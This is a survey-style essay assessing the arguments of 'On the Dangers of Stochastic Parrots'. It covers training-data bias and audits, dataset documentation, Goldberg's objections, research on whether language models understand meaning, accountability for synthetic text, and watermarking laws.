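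Both experiments test what models predict about other people, which is not quite the same as testing the attitudes in their ordinary answers. They also reveal an assumption in the original argument, that older attitudes are less inclusive. In Bangladesh, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018, so an out-of-date model would give more democratic answers than the public there.

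For well-documented social changes, value-lock therefore means a delay of a few years, which is much less serious than Bender and her co-authors feared. As they also point out, retraining does not help movements that the press ignores, because there is little text about them to learn from. A newer concern is that models might themselves slow social change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and then learn from the text those users write, until a population settles on false beliefs. The paper reports some evidence that this feedback loop exists, but the larger claim remains a hypothesis.

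### Encoded bias and the limits of audits

Bender and colleagues cite many studies in which models had learned prejudices. BERT, for example, associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Several models showed more bias against people in two marginalised groups at once than would be expected from the bias against each group separately.

Dodge and colleagues tried to trace one such bias to its source. They took a model derived from one trained on C4 and asked it 294,000 questions, such as whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. Jewish people were among the groups its answers favoured most, and Arabs were among those favoured least. In C4 itself, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles and absent from Al Jazeera's. These results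 fit the theory that models learn bias from their data, but proving it would require training a second model on altered data and comparing the two.

Later studies support the broad claim about dominant viewpoints. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that gives models psychological tests and value surveys, finds a general tendency toward Western liberal values, which are a hegemonic viewpoint on a world scale. This finding fits much less well with the stronger claim in *Stochastic Parrots* that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in English training data than in the population. The paper cites a count of 63,000 documents from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's data, but a count can't show over-representation without a population figure to compare it with. Gururangan and colleagues found that GPT-3's filter gave higher scores to school newspapers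 from Democratic-leaning counties, which would not be expected if the filter favoured the far right.

Audits can reveal particular biases, but Bender and her co-authors argue that audits can't find them all. One of their three reasons is that audits usually rely on automated tools, which may be biased themselves. Perspective, a widely used program for scoring toxicity, gave sentences higher scores merely because they named a marginalised group.

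Filters still flag text about some groups more often than others. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested three guardrails, models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. All three flagged sentences about transgender people roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences about cisgender people. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 30% of sentences mentioning women and 19% of those mentioning men. Every sentence in this comparison had already triggered at least one training-data filter, so the rates for ordinary text would be lower. Two student annotators would have kept 91% of the flagged sentences they read, but the researchers had picked many of those sentences because the programs disagreed on them.

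Auditors also have to decide in advance which groups to check. Most of the studies Bender and her co-authors cite start from categories that American law protects, such as race and gender. An audit built on those categories could easily miss prejudice based on caste.

Choosing any measure of appropriate text means taking a side in a social dispute. Men and women judge online sexual harassment differently, for instance, and the #MeToo movement changed many people's minds about what is acceptable. When Stranisci and colleagues' two annotators reviewed advertisements for sex work, they marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities, and wanted to keep 22 others so that sex workers would remain visible. A more accurate classifier wouldn't settle that disagreement, because somebody would first have to decide which answers it should learn as correct.

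### Documentation debt

If audits of a finished model can't find every bias, it helps to know what data the model was trained on. Bender and colleagues say developers incur "documentation debt" when their datasets are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. They propose that developers budget for documentation when they plan a dataset, and collect only as much text as they can document within that budget. They also want developers to choose what to include, and to seek out communities that are under-represented online, instead of collecting everything and then trying to remove the worst of it.

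Dodge and colleagues showed that a dataset can be partly documented after it has been built. They documented C4, which has 156 billion tokens, two years after Google collected it. They recommend describing where the text came from, what it contains and what the filters removed. They found that the largest single source was Google's patent website, some of whose text is machine translation, and that the dataset contained answers to several tests used to evaluate models. But they could only estimate who had written the pages, and they could do the work only because Google had published its method.

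The effect of the proposed limit on data collection depends on how much documentation is enough, which the paper doesn't say. If somebody has to read everything, even BERT's dataset was too large, because it would take 25 years to read. If statistics and samples are enough, developers can document very large datasets, and the limit hardly restricts them.

Some developers have followed the advice, at least in spirit. Gebru and others proposed datasheets in 2018 as standard descriptions of a dataset's origin, contents and intended uses, and researchers have since published them for many datasets. The Allen Institute for AI released Dolma, a collection of about 2.5 billion documents, together with its filters, and checked how its toxicity classifier treated different English dialects. For the BLOOM model, researchers held events at which language communities chose websites to include in the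 training data, which is close to the deliberate selection that "Stochastic Parrots" recommends.

Developers of the leading commercial models mostly disclose little about their training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found a period of openness, which they attribute partly to "Stochastic Parrots", followed by a decline in disclosure. Google's report on its Gemma model describes the filtering in a few general sentences, and the report on DeepSeek-V3 doesn't mention any filtering of harmful text. This secrecy also limits research on representation, nearly all of which examines public datasets because outsiders can't examine the others.

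Lawmakers have since made some disclosure compulsory. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, though they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The official template has a section for the most heavily used web domains. Such a list would help identify sources, but it wouldn't show which of their pages a filter removed. Voluntary disclosure has got worse. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual academic assessment, the average company score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

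### Goldberg's objections

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language, endorsed most of the paper but disputed its framing. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, published in January 2021, before the conference, Goldberg mainly objected that the problems have nothing to do with size. Small models can learn from bad data and repeat slurs just as large ones can, and Goldberg worried that the focus on size might lead people to wrongly conclude that small models are safe. Gebru replied on social media that "size" included the size of the dataset. Goldberg answered that the paper shows only that a large dataset doesn't guarantee quality, not that it is harmful.

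This is mostly right about bias. The evidence on filters and stereotypes doesn't show that a larger dataset is worse than a smaller one chosen the same way. But some of the paper's concerns are about size. Larger datasets are harder to document, even if software can do some of the work. Models can also memorise personal details from their training data and reveal them in response to certain prompts, and the paper cites a finding that larger models are more vulnerable to this.

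Goldberg also objects that the paper takes one side of a political question without acknowledging the other. As he reads it, the paper argues for models that reflect the world as it should be, while other people might reasonably want a model of language as people actually use it. A program that has never seen a slur can't detect one. Historians need models that reproduce the prejudices of their sources, and novelists write offensive characters.

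Readers replied beneath the post that the paper doesn't call for models without slurs. The text supports them, since it criticizes C4's word list for removing writing in which LGBTQ people reclaim slurs. Another reply was that raw web text isn't a faithful record of how people use language. This is the better answer, because every stage from participation to filtering changes what ends up in the data, so a developer who leaves the data unchanged still accepts choices other people made about what to include.

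Goldberg's stronger objection is about who decides what language is acceptable. Bender and her co-authors acknowledge that building definitions of acceptable speech into software is "necessarily political", but they don't explain how to choose between communities that disagree. Goldberg suggested handling offensive language case by case in the application instead of in the language model. Developers have largely done this: they train on broad web data, then use further training and guardrails to control the answers. A model can now recognise a slur without using it, but developers still have to choose whose language is acceptable when they do the later training and build guardrails like the ones that flag women more often than men.

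## Whether language models understand, and who answers for their text

Bender and colleagues give two separate arguments against taking a language model's text at face value. They first argue that language models don't understand language, based on what a system can learn from text. They also argue that readers make sense of a text by imagining what its writer wanted to get across, even when nobody wrote it. The phrase "stochastic parrot" covers both arguments, but evidence against the first may not weaken the second.

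### Form without meaning

The first argument comes from *Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller of Saarland University. They define form as the visible or audible part of language, such as letters on a page. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across, and it concerns something outside language. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that people can use e to convey. For example, a guest who says "it's stuffy in here" may want someone to open a window, and a host who understands infers that intent from the expression. Bender and Koller argue that a model's training data contains only the expressions, so the model can't learn which intents go with them.

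They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns from statistical patterns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A describes a new catapult for throwing coconuts, it can answer that it's a great idea, because B used to greet A's inventions that way. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

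In slides about this work, Bender adds that babies don't learn a language from television or radio alone. They need to interact with people.

Bender and colleagues argue that high scores on tests of language understanding do not prove that models understand, because models can pass such tests by using accidental clues. They rely partly on a 2019 study by Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao of a test in which test-takers are given a claim and a reason and must choose which of two further statements connects them. BERT scored 77%, three points below untrained people, but words such as "not" appeared more often in the right statements than in the wrong ones. Niven and Kao removed this clue by adding a version of each question with the claim negated and the answers swapped. BERT's best score then fell to 53%, where guessing would give 50%.

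This shows that BERT's score on that test measured something other than understanding. Bender and colleagues concluded more broadly that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in such systems, but a few flawed tests can't establish that. They also feared that the scores were misdirecting research. About 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT, and they thought some of this effort should have gone into methods that capture meaning or work for more languages.

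### The reader's part

The second argument starts with conversation, in which speakers rely on common ground and each keeps a rough picture of what the other knows and wants. Readers also form a partial picture of a text's writer, even when the writer is a stranger. Bender and colleagues argue that a language model's text has no such writer, so readers themselves supply the coherence they find in it.

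"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives the example of an answer from GPT-3 about Dmitry Utkin, the leader of the Russian mercenary company Wagner. The answer reads as if someone had looked up his year of birth, his military commands and the year he entered parliament, but Utkin never sat in parliament.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". The paper argues that the model's text is not based on communicative intent, "any model of the world" or a model of what the reader is thinking.

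Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through this passage sentence by sentence and reads it as a claim about what the text is based on, not about everything a chatbot contains. He argues that a chatbot that looks up whether a train has left is more useful but is still responding to text about the train. This reading makes the claim easier to defend, but the claim then also applies to a person who checks the timetable on a phone. Salvaggio finds it hardest to accept that the text isn't based on any model of the reader, since companies adjust their chatbots' answers to suit an imagined reader.

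The authors have since explained the phrase "stochastic parrot" mainly as a warning about how people interpret the models' text. In *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot 🦜*, Mitchell (2026) says the phrase was meant to name the mistake of concluding that language models are intelligent because they produce fluent language, which people associate with intelligence. In *Unsafe AI for Education*, an interview about the metaphor, Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025) discussed how careless metaphors, and talk of machines as if they were people, can hide harms and help people avoid responsibility.

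But in a 2024 lecture at Harvey Mudd College, Bender repeated her claim that a language model can learn only about form, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. The claim can be tested, and critics have attacked each of its premises.

### Whether text alone is enough

One objection is that a large enough body of text contains some information about what its words mean. A table of distances between cities is enough to draw a map of them, though not to tell which way is north. Similarly, the way people use the words "bear", "stick" and "spear" might reveal a good deal about how those things are related. The octopus had overheard only two people chatting, but the text used to train a model on the web includes survival manuals, so the model can probably produce something useful about bears.

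Bender told TIME that anyone who wants a system to learn something absent from its training data is "expecting magic". Her critics can agree, because the dispute is about how much the data contains. Under Bender and Koller's definition, the missing part is intents, but people often state their intentions in writing or describe what happened after somebody spoke. Text by itself can't connect the word "bear" to any actual bear.

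The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas drew on the writings of Helen Keller, who was Deafblind, to argue that no single sense is necessary for forming concepts. Bender (2026) objects that he can't show that language models have inner lives and relationships as people do, and that the comparison dehumanises Deafblind people. Keller's case shows that people can manage without sight and hearing, but it is weak evidence that text alone is enough, because she learned words by touch from a teacher who spelled them into her hand. This fits Bender's view that learning a language takes interaction.

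### Models that learn from more than text

The premise that models learn only from form is out of date for most current chatbots. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, uses "LLM" for systems that may also process images, computer code and commands to other software. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, describe three common methods:

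- The model learns to imitate step-by-step solutions that people have written.
- People rank the model's answers. A second model learns their preferences and scores further answers, and the first model learns to score higher.
- The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, and software checks whether its answers are right.

Running a program and checking the result connects the code to what it does, and a photograph connects a word to how something looks. Bender and Koller had allowed that a system might learn some meaning from such data, so their argument no longer fully applies to these models and doesn't rule out understanding in them. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) makes a similar point about the phrase, which it says people coined for models that only predicted text and were nothing like today's.

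Kempt and Lavie think the parrot metaphor suited early models but that developers and the public should now abandon it. Unlike parrots, reasoning models gain information from their own output, because they write out intermediate steps, find mistakes in them and try again. Kempt and Lavie still consider these models brittle, because they lack common sense and direct experience of the world. Bender and colleagues had feared that people would overestimate language models, but Kempt and Lavie worry that people who think of chatbots as parrots will underestimate them, and so be less prepared for the risks and less likely to demand regulation.

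Even Salvaggio, who is sympathetic to the paper, now prefers "stochastic flocks" to "stochastic parrots" for systems made up of several agents (Cybernetic Forests, *on flocks*).

### Looking inside a network

Researchers can partly test whether a network has "any model of the world" by examining its internal workings. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small Transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists contained only the names of squares, with no board or rules, yet the network learned to predict legal moves almost every time. The researchers then trained simple programs, called probes, to work out from the network's internal activity which squares held which discs. The probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% for an untrained network.

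A probe can pick up information that the network never uses. Li's team therefore altered the network's internal activity to flip a disc on this hidden board, and its predictions changed to match the new position. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, which the network can't have memorised.

The Othello network is a language model by the paper's definition, because its developers trained it only to predict the next item in a sequence. It shows that such training can produce a model of the situation the sequence describes. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the position completely determines which moves are legal, and so keeping track of the board greatly helps prediction. Web text depends on the world much more loosely, and a chatbot may represent some subjects well and others hardly at all.

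### Tests with invented languages and grids

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested models by their outputs. They described invented languages in plain English, without examples, and designed the rules so that correct answers would look nothing like ordinary text. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each of these five setups produced 50 outputs per rule.

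One set of tests used pairs of letters that are rare in English. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for an ordinary story, these pairs made up 0% of the letter pairs in its typical output. When the prompt listed the rare pairs but still asked for ordinary English, they made up 0.2%. When the prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it, they made up 57%, so the model was not just echoing letters from the prompt.

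Another rule required models to add an irrelevant second verb after each verb. When the researchers specified that the second verb should also be unrelated in meaning, the verbs in each pair became less similar for every model. This is hard to do by following common patterns in English, where verbs that occur close together usually have related meanings.

The hardest test required translations between two invented systems, using about 17 rules and none of the characters in the prompt. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the answer key, Qwen with reasoning had a median score of 0.65 and sometimes got the answer exactly right. GPT-4o's median was 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored zero. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can follow the meaning of an instruction even when it conflicts with familiar patterns, but that those patterns still strongly influence them.

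These results are good evidence against the popular version of the parrot claim, that models only reproduce patterns of words that tend to occur together. They don't address communicative intent, and Zimmerman and colleagues do not claim to have found human-like understanding. Llama gave the weakest evidence, and it was the closest to the models of 2020 because it alone had no further training after text prediction. In the story test, its use of rare letter pairs didn't reliably depend on whether the prompt asked for them. The comparison can't show why Llama's evidence was weaker, because the models differ in many other ways.

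An earlier experiment points in the other direction. *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) tested language models on 52 high school physics concepts, such as gravity and buoyancy. Given a Wikipedia definition with the concept's name removed and four choices, GPT-4 picked the right concept 95% of the time. The researchers then drew the same concepts as patterns of coloured squares. A falling apple, for example, became a small shape lower in the second grid than in the first. People chose the right concept for 78–92% of these puzzles, depending on the set. No model scored above 55%, and guessing would give 25%.

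GPT-4o correctly described the objects in the grids and what had changed in 87% of a sample, and giving models practice with grids barely helped, so the grids themselves were not the main obstacle. The researchers took this as proof that the models were stochastic parrots. A less sweeping conclusion is that these models knew the concepts in words but often failed to recognise them in an unfamiliar form, which resembles the steep drop in Zimmerman and colleagues' hardest test. The best models beat guessing by a wide margin, which recalling definitions wouldn't explain. The models also date from January 2025 or before, so we can infer little from their scores about the models of late 2026.

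### Whether correct answers are a matter of chance

In the Harvey Mudd lecture, Bender said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking one a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) provide a strong test of that remark in *TheoPhysEval*. They collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day to solve. One problem is to find the spacing of disturbances in a fluid flowing over a flat plate, which requires simulating the flow. The answers are long decimals or strings of whole numbers, so nobody could guess them.

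GPT-6 Astra, working without human hints, got 49 right when it could search the web and 46 when it couldn't. If it had been as likely to be right as wrong on each problem, the probability of getting at least 49 right would have been about one in 22 trillion.

Memory clearly played a part. Most contributors had adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers. Performance dropped only slightly without web access, and Chandra and colleagues infer from this that the models have memorised much of the literature. But changing a problem changes its answer, so the model still had to rebuild the calculation and carry it out. The problems call for known techniques, not new theories. Some contributors had used AI tools, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out leaks.

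Bender may have meant something narrower, that nothing in a language model steers its output toward the truth, so it produces true and false sentences in the same way. This fairly describes a system trained only to predict text. It doesn't fit models that developers have also trained on problems with checkable answers, because that training rewards correct answers. The description may still be partly true of these models outside subjects such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer.

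### Harm from text that nobody answers for

Bender and colleagues closely link the risks of synthetic text to the fact that it can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it. Their best-known example is a Palestinian man who wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook in 2017. Facebook's software translated this as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The translation system was older than any of the models in the paper, but Bender and colleagues thought that more fluent ones could make such mistakes harder to notice, especially in long passages.

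"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also warns of deliberate misuse. Researchers studying extremism had shown that GPT-3 could write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. An extremist group could easily fill a message board with such text to make newcomers feel that many people agreed with them. This would harm the recruits and, even more, the victims of any violence they committed. The extremism study showed that this was possible, but not that any group had done it.

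In both examples, the harm requires only that readers trust text they have no good reason to trust, so neither depends on the claim that language models lack meaning. The man on Facebook had a communicative intent, as Bender and colleagues point out, and the harm came from a wrong translation that the police trusted. A human interpreter who understood Arabic perfectly but misread the post could have caused the same arrest. In the extremist case, a model that understood its text would probably be more dangerous.

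The claim about meaning gives one reason for distrust. That reason weakens as models become more accurate, but people may then check less often, so the remaining mistakes could do more damage. Bender also argues that even a reliable chatbot couldn't support the "sense-making" that people do when they look for information, according to the abstract of her lecture in Harvey Mudd College's *2024 Bruce J. Nelson Distinguished Speaker Series* (2024). She said in the lecture that a search engine sends people to sources whose origin they can judge, while a chatbot's words "didn't actually come from anybody". Many chatbots now link to their sources, which partly answers this objection, at least for readers who follow the links.

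Accountability depends on institutions as well as technology. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues propose a test for telling communicative intent from software that merely steers a model towards a topic or style. The test is whether the system, or the organisation using it, is accountable for the truth of what the system produces. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had received wrong answers from its chatbot about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and didn't need to decide whether the chatbot understood anything. Under the footnote's test, a court ruling can therefore change whether a chatbot's text counts as carrying communicative intent, even if the model stays the same.

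### Watermarks

Holding someone to account is harder when readers can't tell that a text is synthetic. Bender and colleagues suggested watermarks as one remedy. A typical text watermark uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into groups and slightly favours one group at each step. A reader won't notice, but a program with the key can count how often the favoured words appear.

In 2024 Google researchers reported testing a watermark called SynthID on about 20 million Gemini answers without users noticing any loss of quality, and the company published the code. OpenAI said the same year that it had built a text watermark but was hesitating to release it, partly because people could remove it by having another model reword the text. Short answers and plain facts are also hard to mark because they leave little choice of words. Anyone who runs an openly available model can switch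 the watermark off, so watermarking would do little to stop a determined extremist group.

Some governments have made it compulsory to mark AI-generated content. China has required visible and hidden labels on such content, including text, since September 2025. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text in a way that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027.

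The European law also requires publishers to tell readers when AI has generated a text about a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.
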